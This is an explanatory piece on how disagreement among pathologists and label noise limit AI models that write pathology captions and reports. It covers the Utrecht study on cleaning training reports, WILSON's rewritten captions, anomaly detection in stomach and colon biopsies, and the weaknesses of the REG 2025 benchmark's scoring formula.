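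Grading adds more disagreement. *P16 and Ki67 Immunostains Decrease Intra- and Interobserver Variability in the Diagnosis* cites an earlier study in which five pathologists graded 100 anal biopsies, choosing from seven diagnoses. Weighted kappas ranged from 0.17 to 0.60. Pathologists have responded by merging three grades into two and by adding stains. Agreement also depends on which feature is graded. *Evaluation of two histological classifications for actinic keratoses* (Schmitz, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) compared a scheme based on how far abnormal cells rise through the epidermis with PRO, a scheme based on how the base of the epidermis grows downwards. Raters agreed more when using PRO. The epidermis grades in the 2022 captions were based on dysplasia, and a template based on downward growth might have given the model more consistent labels.

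The mouth study suggests that pathologists disagree about the features listed in a microscopic description as well as about diagnoses. Among its six features, kappa ranged from 0.21 for dividing cells above the lowest layer to 0.50 for loss of the normal layering, and the observers agreed about the dividing cells in only 28% of cases. Replacing a diagnosis with a description therefore doesn't remove the inconsistency. Asking experts to judge finished text doesn't remove it either, since the pathologists who rated HistoGPT's reports also disagreed with each other.

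### The ceiling on a perfect model's score

Label noise is the share of labels that are wrong. It limits the accuracy any model can show, because a correct answer counts as an error when the label is wrong.

The two pathologists with a kappa of 0.6 show how large the effect is. Assume that each lesion has a true label and that each pathologist errs independently on a share e of the lesions. With two possible labels, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

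(1 − e)² + e² = 0.8, which gives e ≈ 0.113

Each pathologist is right about 89% of the time, so a perfect model scored against either of them would reach about 89%. A model that is truly right on 90% of lesions would score about 81%, so the pathologists' errors would shrink the 10-point gap between the two models to about 8.

But the errors may not be spread evenly. Suppose that 60 of the 100 lesions are clear and everyone labels them correctly, while on the other 40 each pathologist is in effect guessing at random. Two pathologists still agree on 80 lesions (60 plus half of 40), and kappa is still 0.6 if both labels are equally common. A perfect model, though, matches either pathologist on only 80 lesions. The same kappa is therefore compatible with a ceiling of 89% or 80%, and the ceiling is lower still if pathologists make the same mistakes, because those count as agreement.

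Real data give a similar figure, with the German hospitals' routine diagnoses matching the expert panel's in 85.1% of cases. A model that always agreed with the panel would therefore score 85.1% against the hospitals' labels, and a model could score higher only by matching some diagnoses that the panel rejected. Some of those diagnoses may have been right, because the hospitals could use further stains, while the panel saw only routinely stained slides and basic patient details.

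Errors accumulate in captions because each one combines several choices. The 2022 template required seven. If the labels for each choice were 88.7% reliable and the errors were independent, only about 43% of the reference captions would be entirely correct (0.887⁷), so even a perfect model would match the whole caption less than half the time.

With enough training examples, random labelling errors partly cancel out, so a model can become more consistent than the people who labelled its data. A reader's consistent habits don't cancel out, and a model that learns them scores well on that reader's test cases. Accuracy above the expected ceiling is therefore a reason to check how the labels were made.

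### Why two pathologists write different things

Two pathologists can describe the same slide differently because more than one description is true, because they place the boundaries between categories at different points on a continuous range, or because one of them has made a mistake. An agreement score doesn't distinguish between these causes, although each calls for a different response.

A slide often has more than one correct description. Pathologists gave the same mole different terms, many of which would have led to the same treatment, so Elmore and colleagues grouped the terms into classes before measuring agreement. Slides can also contain more than one finding. Researchers in the breast study recorded the most severe diagnosis when a pathologist noted several, while those using slides from a German hospital recorded the largest tumour when a slide contained more than one. A slide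 with a large mole beside a small melanoma would therefore be labelled a melanoma under the breast study's rule and a mole under the German one. A model that named the other lesion would be marked wrong, as the 2022 model was when a patch showed two findings.

Full-thickness dysplasia, which separates carcinoma in situ from actinic keratosis, is a conventional cutoff on a continuous range. Abnormal keratinocytes may fill a third of the epidermis, half of it, or all but a thin layer at the surface. If a few orderly cells remain at the top, two pathologists may see the same thing and still choose different names, because one requires every layer to be abnormal and the other accepts nearly every layer. Both would probably agree that abnormal cells fill about nine tenths of the epidermis. Clinical Lab Products' *Study examines diagnostic accuracy pathologists interpreting breast biopsies* quotes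 an editorial on the breast study that makes the general point that breast disease is a biological continuum while treatment requires specific diagnoses.

There are clinical reasons for setting the cutoff at full thickness. According to PathologyOutlines, an online pathology reference, invasive tumours that arise from classical Bowen disease are more likely to spread than those that arise from actinic keratosis. This justifies treating the whole lesion and checking that it has gone. It is also easier to see whether any normal layer remains than to estimate whether the abnormal cells fill 60% or 70% of the epidermis.

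But the risk probably does not jump when the last normal layer disappears. Thickness also leaves out what happens at the base, where some actinic keratoses send down finger-like projections that are hard to tell from invasion. A review by Christensen and colleagues at Northwestern University, summarised in Healio's *Need for consensus in diagnostic practices for actinic keratoses squamous cell carcinoma* (2023), found no consensus on the key microscopic features or on how they relate to prognosis. Disagreement over whether a lesion is actinic keratosis or carcinoma in situ often has modest practical consequences, because dermatologists use freezing and fluorouracil cream for both. Disagreement about whether cells have crossed the basement membrane matters much more.

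Real mistakes are rarer, and distance along the scale helps to find them. In the mole study, pathologists put a thicker invasive melanoma in the class of ordinary moles in 68 of 2,283 readings (3%). In the breast study, they called an invasive cancer benign in 3 of 663 readings. The German hospitals' diagnoses contradicted all eight experts in 11 cases. Distance is only a clue, though. One of the breast specialists first read a lesion as invasive cancer, but the panel later agreed it was a radial scar, a benign growth that can closely imitate invasive cancer.

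Rakha, Shaaban and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual diagnostic framework for evaluating histopathology grey zones*, propose a better test for mistakes, which is whether a reasonably competent pathologist could have defended the diagnosis with the information available at the time. When the choice is between atypical ductal hyperplasia (the main form of breast atypia) and low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, either diagnosis often passes because the criteria allow both. Diagnosing fat necrosis (a harmless reaction to injury) as invasive cancer does not. They wrote the framework for legal disputes and have not tested it on real cases, but it would suit generated text. For example, a generated "severe dysplasia" where the reference has "moderate" may be defensible, but "margins clear" is not if the tumour touches the edge.

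### How doctors read cautious wording

Pathologists often use cautious phrases to describe borderline cases, and readers disagree about what those phrases mean. Lindley, Gillies and Hassell (2014), in *Communicating diagnostic uncertainty in surgical pathology reports*, found expressions of uncertainty in 35% of 1,500 reports. They asked 76 physicians what percentage of certainty each common phrase conveyed, and the answers varied widely.

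Jaber, Ammar and Sughayer (2024), in *Communicating uncertainty in pathology reports*, also asked whether doctors would start treatment based on such phrases. At a cancer centre in Jordan, 7 pathologists and 29 clinicians rated the certainty of nine phrases, each attached to an invented diagnosis, from 1 (lowest) to 10. Clinicians' ratings of "cannot rule out" ranged from 1 to 10. Pathologists rated "indefinite for" 4 or 5, while clinicians' ratings ranged from 1 to 8. Almost half of the clinicians, but none of the pathologists, would have started treatment based on "suspicious for". Most respondents would have treated based on "cannot exclude" but not "cannot rule out", although the two phrases mean the same thing.

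The last result probably reflects the treatment as well as the wording, since "cannot exclude" came with a fungal infection of the lung and "cannot rule out" came with pancreatic cancer. But differences between cases don't explain why clinicians disagreed about the same phrase, because they all read the same invented case for each one. With only seven pathologists, most differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

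Clinicians misread more than cautious phrases. In *Clinicians are from Mars and pathologists are from Venus* (Powsner, Costa and Homer, 2000), surgeons answered questions about typical reports with the reports in front of them, and misunderstood them 30% of the time. Experienced surgeons did better but still made errors. Streamlined formatting, which the researchers had expected to help, made comprehension worse, perhaps because the surgeons knew where to look in the old layout. Clinicians do ask for brevity, though. In *Clinicians talk shop* (Titus, 2003), a urologist wanted the conclusion on the first line, even when it was only "Suspicious but not diagnostic for cancer", the kind of phrase the Jordanian doctors disagreed about.

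A model that writes free text may use a cautious phrase such as "suspicious for" because similar training reports contained it, whatever probability the model would give the diagnosis. A clinician would take the phrase as the judgement of someone who had weighed the evidence. Benchmarks may not expose this problem. For example, the organisers of REG 2025, a competition for report-writing models, removed equivocal cases from the data.

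### Testing the remedies

A panel of pathologists is the usual remedy for unreliable labels, but it corrects individual mistakes far better than it resolves borderline cases. If three readers each err independently on 11.3% of lesions, their majority is wrong on only about 3.5%, and the highest score a perfect model can get rises from 89% to above 96%. If the disagreement instead comes from 40 borderline lesions on which each reader is equally likely to choose either label, so is the majority, and the highest possible score stays at 80%.

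Of the 18 experts invited to join the German panel, 8 finished the work. They failed to reach a majority on 72 lesions, so the most experienced expert decided those alone. That expert diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any of the others and non-invasive melanoma less often, so the labels for the hardest lesions partly reflect one person's threshold for calling a melanoma invasive. Discussion does not guarantee agreement either. *Actinic keratosis metrics* describes an experiment in which 12 dermatologists counted actinic keratoses on nine patients before and after a consensus discussion. Their reliability was measured by intraclass correlation, which assesses agreement on numbers as kappa does on labels. It ranged from −0.06 to 0.54 before the discussion and from 0.12 to 0.66 after it.

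Changes in laboratory practice may improve consistency more. At one German hospital, two pathologists had to agree on every melanoma diagnosis, and the laboratory routinely used immunostains on suspicious cases. Its diagnoses differed from the panel's in 5.7% of cases, compared with 17.5 to 19.3% at the five other hospitals with enough cases to compare. The hospital also shared findings from microscopy of the living skin before surgery, so it is unclear which practice lowered the rate. Still, the comparison suggests that better evidence at the time of diagnosis gives better labels than re-reading the same slide later.

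Accepting several references works well when several descriptions are true. A list of equivalent terms, for example, would stop a scorer from penalising "Bowen disease" where the reference has "squamous cell carcinoma in situ". It works less well when diagnoses fall along a continuous range. For one breast biopsy that the panel called atypia, 9 of 27 participants chose benign, 13 chose atypia and 5 chose ductal carcinoma in situ. If a scorer accepted every answer given, a model could hardly be wrong on that case, even though those answers could lead to anything from no treatment to surgery. A scorer could require a minimum share of votes, but that threshold would also be arbitrary.

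Soft labels keep the votes instead of picking a winner. For that biopsy, the training target would be 33% benign, 48% atypia and 19% carcinoma in situ, and a standard penalty for the model's probabilities would be

L = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

where pₖ is the share of pathologists who chose label k and qₖ is the probability that the model gives it. The penalty is smallest when the two sets of numbers match, so the model learns to be unsure where pathologists are. Soft labels need many readers, however. With eight votes split five to three, the estimated share of 62.5% has a standard error of about 17 percentage points. The votes also mix causes, since three dissenters may have a different threshold or may have missed something.

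Lesions vary along a continuous range, so a continuous score suits them. If software reported the percentage of the epidermis filled by abnormal cells, lesions at 88% and 92% would get similar scores instead of opposite diagnoses. But numbers can be unreliable too, as the dermatologists' counts showed. Somebody also has to define an abnormal cell before software can measure how far such cells extend, and the mouth study found poor agreement on several of the features that would go into the definition. Treatment still needs a threshold, but the report could show how close the lesion is to it.

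The remaining option is to state the uncertainty outright. Elmore and colleagues recommend adding standard sentences to pathology reports warning that pathologists often disagree about lesions in the middle classes. They cite a precedent in radiology, where doctors who received spine reports with added evidence statements prescribed fewer narcotics. Clearer wording can also help. In *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, reviewers re-graded the wording of scan reports against fixed levels of certainty without looking at the scans again, and the share of indeterminate reports fell from 15.5% to 12.0%. More than three quarters of the indeterminate reports remained indeterminate, so most of the doubt did not come from careless phrasing.

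Pathologists have some sense of when their readings are less reliable. In the breast study, their readings matched the panel 79% of the time when they felt confident and 60% when they did not. A model's statement of uncertainty would need to pass a stricter check, called calibration. Among all the lesions to which it gives a 70% probability of carcinoma in situ, about 70% should turn out to be carcinoma in situ. That check needs trustworthy labels, which are scarcest for borderline lesions. Whether doctors would use such percentages needs testing too. An internist whom Titus interviewed cited research that only 3% of practising doctors use a test's sensitivity and specificity when they interpret its result, so a percentage in a report could be accurate and still go unused.

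## What it takes to grow from a word list to free text

Even with perfectly consistent labels, a caption model would have too few examples. The 2022 template had 19 terms, whereas pathologists use thousands. A model needs many examples of a term paired with the right tissue before it can use the term correctly, and most findings in pathology are rare. Thomas and colleagues wrote that natural language would require deciding how much of each image to describe, and then collecting a dataset large enough for that level of detail.

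### Why each new term needs more data

The 2022 template allowed 2,000 possible descriptions. Adding one independent yes-or-no finding, such as whether the abnormal cells extend into a hair follicle, doubles that number to 4,000. Adding ten such findings multiplies the original 2,000 by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which gives about 2 million. The study's 8,490 patches would then provide one patch for every 241 possible descriptions.

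A realistic vocabulary is much larger. For *WILSON*, the model that writes diagnostic text for a whole patient, a pathologist listed 991 keywords, and a typical slide received five to seven of them. There are about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose six keywords from 991, so specifying one choice takes about 50 yes-or-no answers, compared with 11 for the template. These figures overstate the variety, because many combinations are impossible and some keywords imply others. For example, a slide with the keyword "serous carcinoma" can also have "carcinoma" and "malignancy".

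A model does not need an example of every combination of findings. If each finding looks the same whatever else is on the slide, the model can learn them one at a time, and adding ten terms requires examples of only those ten findings. But findings often change each other's appearance. Inflammation can enlarge the nuclei of healthy keratinocytes until they resemble mild dysplasia, so a model needs to see inflamed skin both with and without dysplasia.

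Combinations of findings quickly become rare. If three unrelated findings occur in 5%, 2% and 1% of cases, all three occur together in 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01 of cases, or 1 in 100,000. A collection of 200 cases would almost certainly contain none with all three. The Mayo Clinic archive behind WILSON, with 1,454,318 cases, would contain about 15.

### Labelling slides by hand

One way to enlarge the vocabulary is to have experts label more slides with terms from an ontology, a structured list of coded concepts with defined links between them. SNOMED CT, an international terminology for health records, has more than 330,000 concepts according to *Standard Lexicons, Coding Systems and Ontologies for Interoperability and Semantic Computation*, although many of them, such as drugs and medical devices, never appear on a slide. It also did well in a comparison of ontologies for naming body parts in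 medical images, scoring 10.28 against 4.81 for the International Classification of Diseases in *Report of the HIMSS-SIIM Enterprise Imaging Community Data Standards Evaluation Workgroup*. However, the group received answers to its questions for only three of the eleven candidates.

An ontology gives synonyms a single code, but it does not settle the boundaries between grades of dysplasia or supply the labelled slides.

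*Proactive Construction of an Annotated Imaging Database for Artificial Intelligence Training* describes 101 colon slides and 99 skin slides that annotators at a Swedish hospital labelled with ontology terms. They outlined the tissue layers and every significant abnormality, drawing 16,741 outlines on the skin slides alone. The 52 abnormal colon slides covered 15 types of abnormality, and the 49 abnormal skin slides covered 13. If each slide showed only one type, that would be three or four slides per type, far too few to teach a model what each type looks like.

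The work took about 360 hours, or 1.8 hours per slide. At that pace, labelling the 189,291 slides used to train WILSON would take about 340,000 hours, or roughly 190 years of full-time work for one person. Writing a caption is faster than outlining every region, but even at ten minutes per slide, captioning them all would take one person more than 17 years.

Thomas and colleagues raised a different objection, that the terms in the Swedish labels belong to different magnifications. The smallest region the annotators outlined in the colon was 300 micrometres across, but a patch of 256 by 256 pixels from the same scan is only about 128 micrometres across. A patch from the middle of a large region could therefore carry a label for a structure that does not fit inside it. Some labels also recorded where in the colon the tissue came from, which is hard to see at any magnification. A model trained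 on such patches would have to guess at both kinds of label.

The 2022 study avoided this by using a fixed window. Each patch covered about a third of a millimetre, and the researchers rotated it so that the epidermis lay flat. A pathologist helped choose terms that suited that view. This made the captions fit the images but excluded anything a pathologist can see only by zooming out, such as the outline of the whole lesion.

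Pathologists already mark slides during routine work, and those marks could reduce the cost of labelling. However, *Standardized Clinical Annotation of Digital Histopathology Slides at the Point of Diagnosis* (2023) describes the current marks as arbitrary and inconsistent, and proposes a standard list of 167 entities. Other researchers avoid hand labelling by extracting concepts from existing pathology reports, as in ExaMode, a project on colon, cervical and lung cancer and coeliac disease. These labels cost little, but they apply to a whole slide and do not show where on it the finding is.

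### What clinical reports teach a model

Hospitals have millions of reports, each linked to its slides and written in the vocabulary that pathologists use. But a pathologist writing a report knows things that the routine slide does not show. The forearm report, for example, records immunostain results, and it could also include the patient's history or the specimen's size before it was cut.

Training penalises a model for failing to predict those words. The usual penalty for a report of T tokens is

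L = −(1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, slide)

where wₜ is the token at position t. The formula treats every token alike, whether the evidence for it is on the slide or in a laboratory result. The model can lower its penalty on the stain results only by learning how often each result accompanies a given appearance.

Suppose that 70% of reports on lesions with a certain appearance record a positive stain and 30% a negative one, and that nothing else on the slide helps predict the result. The training penalty is lowest when the model gives "positive" a probability of 70%. If the model then samples its words from those probabilities, it states the wrong result in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of cases. If it always writes the more likely result, it is wrong in 30%. It would also report a stain result for patients whose tissue nobody had stained.

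Lucassen, van de Luijtgaarden and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Importance of Text Preprocessing for Multimodal Representation Learning* that published reports from TITAN, a whole-slide model, and PathChat, a pathology chatbot, include molecular test results. They tested whether cleaning the training reports prevents such statements. Their data, from Utrecht, included 42,433 slides of 19,636 growths of pigment cells, about 82% of which were common moles.

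Language models translated the reports from Dutch and split them into short statements. The researchers then made two versions of each report, one with every statement and one with only the descriptions of cells and tissue on the routine stain. This filtering removed about a third of the words, reducing the total from 2.13 million to 1.43 million. In reports on common moles, 25.3% of the words described something other than the routine slide, compared with 43.0% for other lesions, probably because pathologists order more tests when a lesion is difficult.

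The researchers trained the same model to write reports from each version. A skin pathologist then compared both models' reports with the original for 50 test cases. The pathologist saw only the slides and did not know who or what had written each report. The table gives averages per report. A score of 1 means the report would be useless even as a starting point, and 5 means it needs almost no changes.

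| Lesions | Source of the report | Factual errors | Unverifiable statements | Important omissions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common moles (25) | Model trained on full reports | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| | Model trained on cleaned reports | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| | Pathologist | 0.5 | Not counted | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| Other lesions (25) | Model trained on full reports | 2.8 | 4.9 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
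| | Model trained on cleaned reports | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| | Pathologist | 0.9 | Not counted | 0.3 | 3.6 |

Cleaning removed all the unverifiable statements, a strong result even for a small test. It barely reduced factual errors, which fell from 1.9 to 1.7 per report across all 50 cases. Lucassen and colleagues' conclusion that cleaning prevents hallucination therefore holds only for statements that the slide can neither confirm nor refute. A false description of visible tissue is also a hallucination, and it may be harder to catch. A pathologist who ordered no stains will notice a stain result in the draft, but must look at the slide again to catch a wrong description.

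The model trained on cleaned reports also left out more, especially for the less common lesions. The difference in overall scores is less certain than the difference in unverifiable statements, because one pathologist, a co-author, gave all the ratings and they varied widely between cases. That pathologist also found 0.7 factual errors per report in the original reports, so some of the errors attributed to the models are probably disagreements between readers.

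Full reports did have one advantage when models had to match slides to their own reports among 1,970 test cases. The model trained on full reports put the right report in its top ten 27.9% of the time when it searched full reports, compared with 17.6% for the model trained on cleaned reports when it searched cleaned ones. When both searched cleaned reports, they performed about equally well. The extra text, such as a long list of stains that suggests a difficult lesion, therefore seems to have made reports easier to tell apart without improving the model's reading of the tissue.

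Filtering the output is an alternative to cleaning the training text. Lucassen and colleagues describe an earlier system that used a keyword list to delete details such as the exact body site from finished reports. Such a filter misses any word not on the list and works poorly on whole sentences.

Neither method fully solves the problem that the diagnosis itself may depend on the deleted evidence. The pathologist in the forearm case chose squamous cell carcinoma in situ over Paget disease because of the stains. If cleaning removes the stains and keeps the diagnosis, the model learns to state a conclusion that the routine slide cannot fully support. *Pathology Report Generation and Multimodal Representation Learning for Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (2025) describes a model built on nearly the same data. The researchers openly accepted this risk and kept the conclusions, some of which depended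 partly on further tests, because they considered them too important to withhold.

### Captions rewritten by a language model

For *WILSON*, the language model Gemini wrote three captions from each Mayo Clinic report. Because one report can cover specimens from several organs, Gemini first extracted the passage about a single specimen, which could still include stain and genetic results. It then wrote the captions from that passage, each in fewer than 50 words. Every caption had to name the organ and the diagnosis, include only findings visible on the routine stain, and leave out history and prognosis.

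Those instructions can conflict, because a caption cannot always both name the diagnosis and stay within what the routine stain shows. A caption for Paget disease would leave out the results of additional stains, even though the diagnosis might have depended on them.

Gemini also worked from the text without the slide, so it could judge whether a finding is usually visible on the routine stain but not whether it was visible on that particular slide. A large specimen produces many tissue blocks, and the researchers selected one to represent it. If the report did not identify a key block, they chose the one that the laboratory had most often sent for immunostains. This is a sensible guess, but a caption could still describe a feature that was present only in another block.

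The rewriting produced 5.28 million pairs of images and captions from 178,020 slides, about 30 per slide. The researchers made roughly ten composite images from each slide, each combining views at several magnifications, and paired each image with all three captions. Combining magnifications helps with the problem in the Swedish labels, because one image can show both the tissue layout and the nuclei. But the 30 pairs from a slide all describe the same findings, so the number of slides is a better measure of how much the model had to learn from.

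The choice of slides may matter as much as the wording. Common diseases dominate a hospital archive, so the researchers sorted the specimens into groups by organ and disease and took no more than 350 slides from each group. This left 189,291 slides in 838 groups, with rare diseases making up a much larger share than in the archive. They excluded organs with fewer than 4,000 tissue blocks.

Balancing also changes what the model treats as likely. Suppose a slide fits two diseases equally well, but one is 50 times as common in practice. A model trained on 350 slides of each will rate them as equally likely, although the common one is 50 times as likely. HistoGPT's tendency to name the most common disease is the opposite error. A hospital could correct for either error if it knew how common each disease was among its own patients.

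Five pathologists rated WILSON's text an average of 5.8 out of 10 on Mayo Clinic slides and 4.6 on slides from an outside collection. The researchers did not train a version on unedited reports, so these ratings do not show how much rewriting the reports helped. The Utrecht experiment is better evidence of that, although it covered only one family of skin lesions.

### Fields in place of prose

A model can also avoid much of the difficulty of free text by filling in fields. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Token-Efficient Vision-Language Model for Case-level Pathology Synoptic Report Generation*, trained a model on 43,618 cases with 102,703 slides. Its output has three fields, for the diagnosis, its certainty, and a conclusion. This is much looser than a synoptic cancer report, because it has no field for margins or invasion and the conclusion is free text.

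The certainty field matched the reference in 90% of cases. The diagnosis matched exactly in 17%, and in 33% under a looser rule that only required one diagnosis to contain the other. Under that rule, "carcinoma" would count as correct for "squamous cell carcinoma in situ", although the shorter answer could lead to very different treatment. The 90% may also mean little. If nine in ten reference reports gave the same certainty, a model that always gave that answer would score as well. The three percentages could come from as few as 30 cases, with 27, 5 and 10 matches.

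A senior pathologist reviewed 67 skin cases. The model's diagnosis was exact or clinically equivalent in 12, and HistoGPT's was in 5. Yang and colleagues state that neither model should be considered clinically adequate. Yet both models covered most of the key findings in about two thirds of the cases, so covering the key findings is a poor guide to whether the diagnosis is right.

Fields probably did not cause most of these errors. To save memory, the researchers used low-magnification images, with about 160 patches per slide instead of the 12,248 needed at the usual magnification. Much of the detail in the nuclei is lost at low magnification. The pathologist also noted that some of the reference conclusions seemed to depend on information beyond the slides. Changing the output format does not remove such conclusions from the training data.

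Fields are quick to check and make omissions obvious, as in synoptic reports written by people. They also make testing simpler, because a hospital can measure the model's accuracy on margins separately from its accuracy on fixed wording.

A form works poorly when a specimen contains something its designers did not expect. If the forearm biopsy also contained a small basal cell carcinoma at one edge, a form with a single diagnosis field would have no place for it. Fields also leave out reasoning, such as the pale nests that prompted the stains in that case. A certainty field can record that the diagnosis is probable, but not which alternatives remain or why. A free-text comment can include that information, but it needs the same checking as any other generated prose.

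### A large vocabulary and something new

Free text lets a model write anything, but the model can still recognise only what it has learned to recognise. HistoGPT can write the name of almost any disease, but learning a name from biomedical articles does not help a model recognise the disease in tissue.

A pathologist who meets an unfamiliar tumour can still describe it as, for example, sheets of small round cells with little cytoplasm and many dividing cells. That description may be enough for an expert to work out the diagnosis. A model could do the same if it had learned each of those features from other diseases. To test this, researchers would need to remove a disease from the training data entirely and check whether the model describes its features correctly. Lucassen and colleagues and the WILSON researchers held back patients and slides from training, but not whole diseases, so their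 results do not answer the question. The Utrecht scores for less common lesions are discouraging, though, because the model averaged 2.5 factual errors per report even though it had trained on examples of those lesions.

There is more evidence on the easier task of noticing that something is unusual. Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues studied biopsies of the stomach and colon in *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (2024). Ten common findings accounted for about 90% of cases, and the remaining 10% contained 56 different diseases, including many cancers. Collecting enough examples of all 56 would be very hard, so the researchers trained their models only on the common findings.

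The best method used other tissue, such as prostate, kidney and liver, as a stand-in for rare disease. The researchers trained one network to tell patches showing common stomach findings from patches of other tissue, and another to do the same for the colon. To do this well, a network has to learn in detail what ordinary stomach or colon biopsies look like, and it then tends to give high anomaly scores to anything else. A slide's score is the average score of its highest-scoring 10% of patches.

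A randomly chosen slide with a rare disease scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary slide 95.0% of the time for the stomach and 91.0% for the colon. Guessing would give 50%. On slides from a second hospital with a different scanner, the figures were 94.5% and 85.9%. The models detected cancers best, but failed to recognise intestinal spirochaetosis, a bacterial infection that appears as a thin fuzzy line on the surface of the colon, and pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discoloration.

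Dysplasia caused difficulty here as well. Low-grade adenomas, which are common precancerous growths, shade gradually into the high-grade ones that the researchers wanted the model to flag. They left low-grade adenomas out of the training data so that the model would not learn to treat the whole range as ordinary.

Dippel and colleagues also estimated how many cases a laboratory could clear automatically. The model cleared 36.2% of stomach cases but only 4.2% of colon cases when the threshold was low enough to catch every rare disease in their data. Leaving out the two conditions it could not recognise raised the colon figure to 22.3%. LMU's announcement of the study, *AI in medicine*, quotes the pathologist Klauschen's estimate that AI could diagnose a quarter to a third of cases automatically. For the colon, that estimate depends on leaving out those two conditions.

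A threshold that catches every rare disease in one dataset can still miss future cases. If the threshold sits just below the lowest score among 100 known rare slides, a new rare slide from the same source has about a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below it. The risk could be higher at a hospital with different stains or scanners.

The detector produces a score and a heatmap of suspicious areas, but a pathologist still has to describe and name what is there. It could support a model that writes reports by flagging slides unlike anything in the training data before anyone relies on the generated text. Dippel and colleagues suggest pairing it with software that recognises common diseases, but they tested the detector on its own.

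## Benchmarks that compare generated reports with human ones

A hospital choosing between report-writing models needs to see them scored on the same slides by the same rule. Published studies rarely allow that comparison, because each team tends to use its own data and settings. A benchmark supplies a shared set of slides, a reference report for each, and a formula that scores how closely a generated report matches the reference. In 2025, 24 teams submitted final models to one such benchmark, the REG 2025 competition (for "report generation"). *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes its data and results.

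### One template for 10,494 reports

The organisers collected 10,494 pairs of slides and reports from five institutions in South Korea, Japan, India, Türkiye and Germany. The specimens come from the breast, bladder, cervix, large bowel, lung, prostate and stomach. They include no skin, so the competition could not have tested a model on the forearm biopsy.

The original reports differed in language, structure and terms, so the organisers rewrote them to a single template that gives the organ, the procedure, the type of disease and, where relevant, the grade. Four trainees screened the cases and three board-certified pathologists reviewed them. The organisers standardised the terms, so that "invasive ductal carcinoma" became "invasive carcinoma of no special type". They also left out facts that the image cannot show, such as diagnoses based on clinical information, which avoids much of the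 unverifiable text that Lucassen and colleagues found in ordinary reports. The procedure is an exception, because some reference reports specify whether a doctor used ultrasound to guide the needle, which a slide cannot show.

One complete reference report in REG 2025 reads "Lung, biopsy; Squamous cell carcinoma". Reports on some cancers add items such as the grade of the nuclei or whether there is dead tumour tissue, but the template has no place for a microscopic description in sentences. A high score on the benchmark is therefore evidence that a model can report diagnoses and a few fixed items accurately, but much weaker evidence that it can write the descriptions that many clinicians read.

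Teams trained their models on 8,494 pairs of slides and reports, then generated reports for two test sets of 1,000 slides each, with no patient in more than one set. The Phase 1 slides came from the four Asian and Turkish hospitals that had supplied the training data. Half of the Phase 2 slides came from a German hospital that was new to the models, and Phase 2 counted for 80% of the final score. Prostate and large bowel specimens made up only 32% of the training data but 66% of each test set, so the average scores mostly describe performance on those two organs.

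### Why counting words misses clinical errors

The organisers scored each report with this formula:

score = 0.15 × (ROUGE + BLEU) + 0.4 × KEY + 0.3 × EMB

ROUGE and BLEU measure shared wording. BLEU here means BLEU-4, as in the stomach caption study. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both reports. KEY is the number of medical keywords found in both reports divided by the number found in either. For EMB, a language model turns each report into a list of numbers, and the score measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction.

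A generated sentence can share almost all its words with the reference and still give a different diagnosis. In an invented example about the forearm biopsy, the reference reads, "The abnormal cells fill the epidermis and there is no invasion of the dermis." The generated sentence reads, "The abnormal cells fill the epidermis and there is invasion of the dermis." Omitting "no" changes the diagnosis from carcinoma in situ to invasive cancer.

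All 13 words of the generated sentence occur in the reference, as do 11 of its 12 two-word runs, 9 of its 11 three-word runs and 7 of its 10 four-word runs. BLEU combines these shares and reduces the result slightly because the generated sentence is one word shorter:

BLEU-4 = e^(1 − 14/13) × (13/13 × 11/12 × 9/11 × 7/10)^(1/4) ≈ 0.79

A correct paraphrase scores far lower. METEOR, a third common measure, also counts matching words but gives more weight to how much of the reference the generated text covers.

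| Generated sentence | Correct? | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The abnormal cells fill the epidermis and there is invasion of the dermis." | No | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| "Full-thickness dysplasia without dermal invasion." | Yes | 0 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The organisers knew about this weakness. On the competition's website, *REport Generation in pathology using Pan-Asia Giga-pixel WSIs* (REG2025 Challenge, 2025), they call such measures inadequate for medicine, and their formula gives BLEU and ROUGE only 30% of the weight. But KEY does not help with the example above if the keyword list ignores "no", because the two sentences then contain the same keywords. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the problem, using the example of whether a bladder specimen includes the muscle layer. The muscle layer matters because a pathologist cannot rule out muscle invasion in a specimen without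 it.

They rely on EMB to catch such reversals, but EMB may be too lenient. The lowest average EMB score of any team in Phase 2 was 0.78, and if the false sentence about the forearm scored that low, its total would still be about 0.90. The weakest team in Phase 2 had a KEY score of 0.09, so its reports shared very few keywords with the references, but its EMB score was 0.82. EMB supplied almost four fifths of that team's total of 0.31.

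Some evidence supports the formula. In a smaller Korean competition in 2024, it ranked models in much the same order as pathologists did. This agreement helps in choosing between models, but it depends on averages over many reports, so the formula can still give a high score to a dangerous report.

### Results of the competition

| Team | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICGI | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
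| ICL_PathReport | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| IMAGINE Lab | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Average of the teams in each phase | 0.59 | 0.65 | |

Scores rose when the organisers added German slides, and models did better on them than on the others. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the models work across regions. This is encouraging, since many models lose accuracy at a new hospital, but the German cases may have been easier or more uniform. Teams could also change their systems between phases. IMAGINE Lab's BLEU score rose from 0.09 to 0.69 while its ROUGE score rose only from 0.75 to 0.86, which looks more like the result of fixing the output format than of interpreting the slides better.

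The most successful teams treated a report as a set of categories. ICL_PathReport built a tree of small classifiers that chose the organ first, then the diagnosis, then the subtype and grade. ICGI, the overall winner, used a decoder that wrote text token by token but blocked any short sequence of tokens absent from the training reports. In Phase 2, teams that organised reports by category scored about 0.14 higher on BLEU and 0.18 higher on KEY than teams that treated them as plain text.

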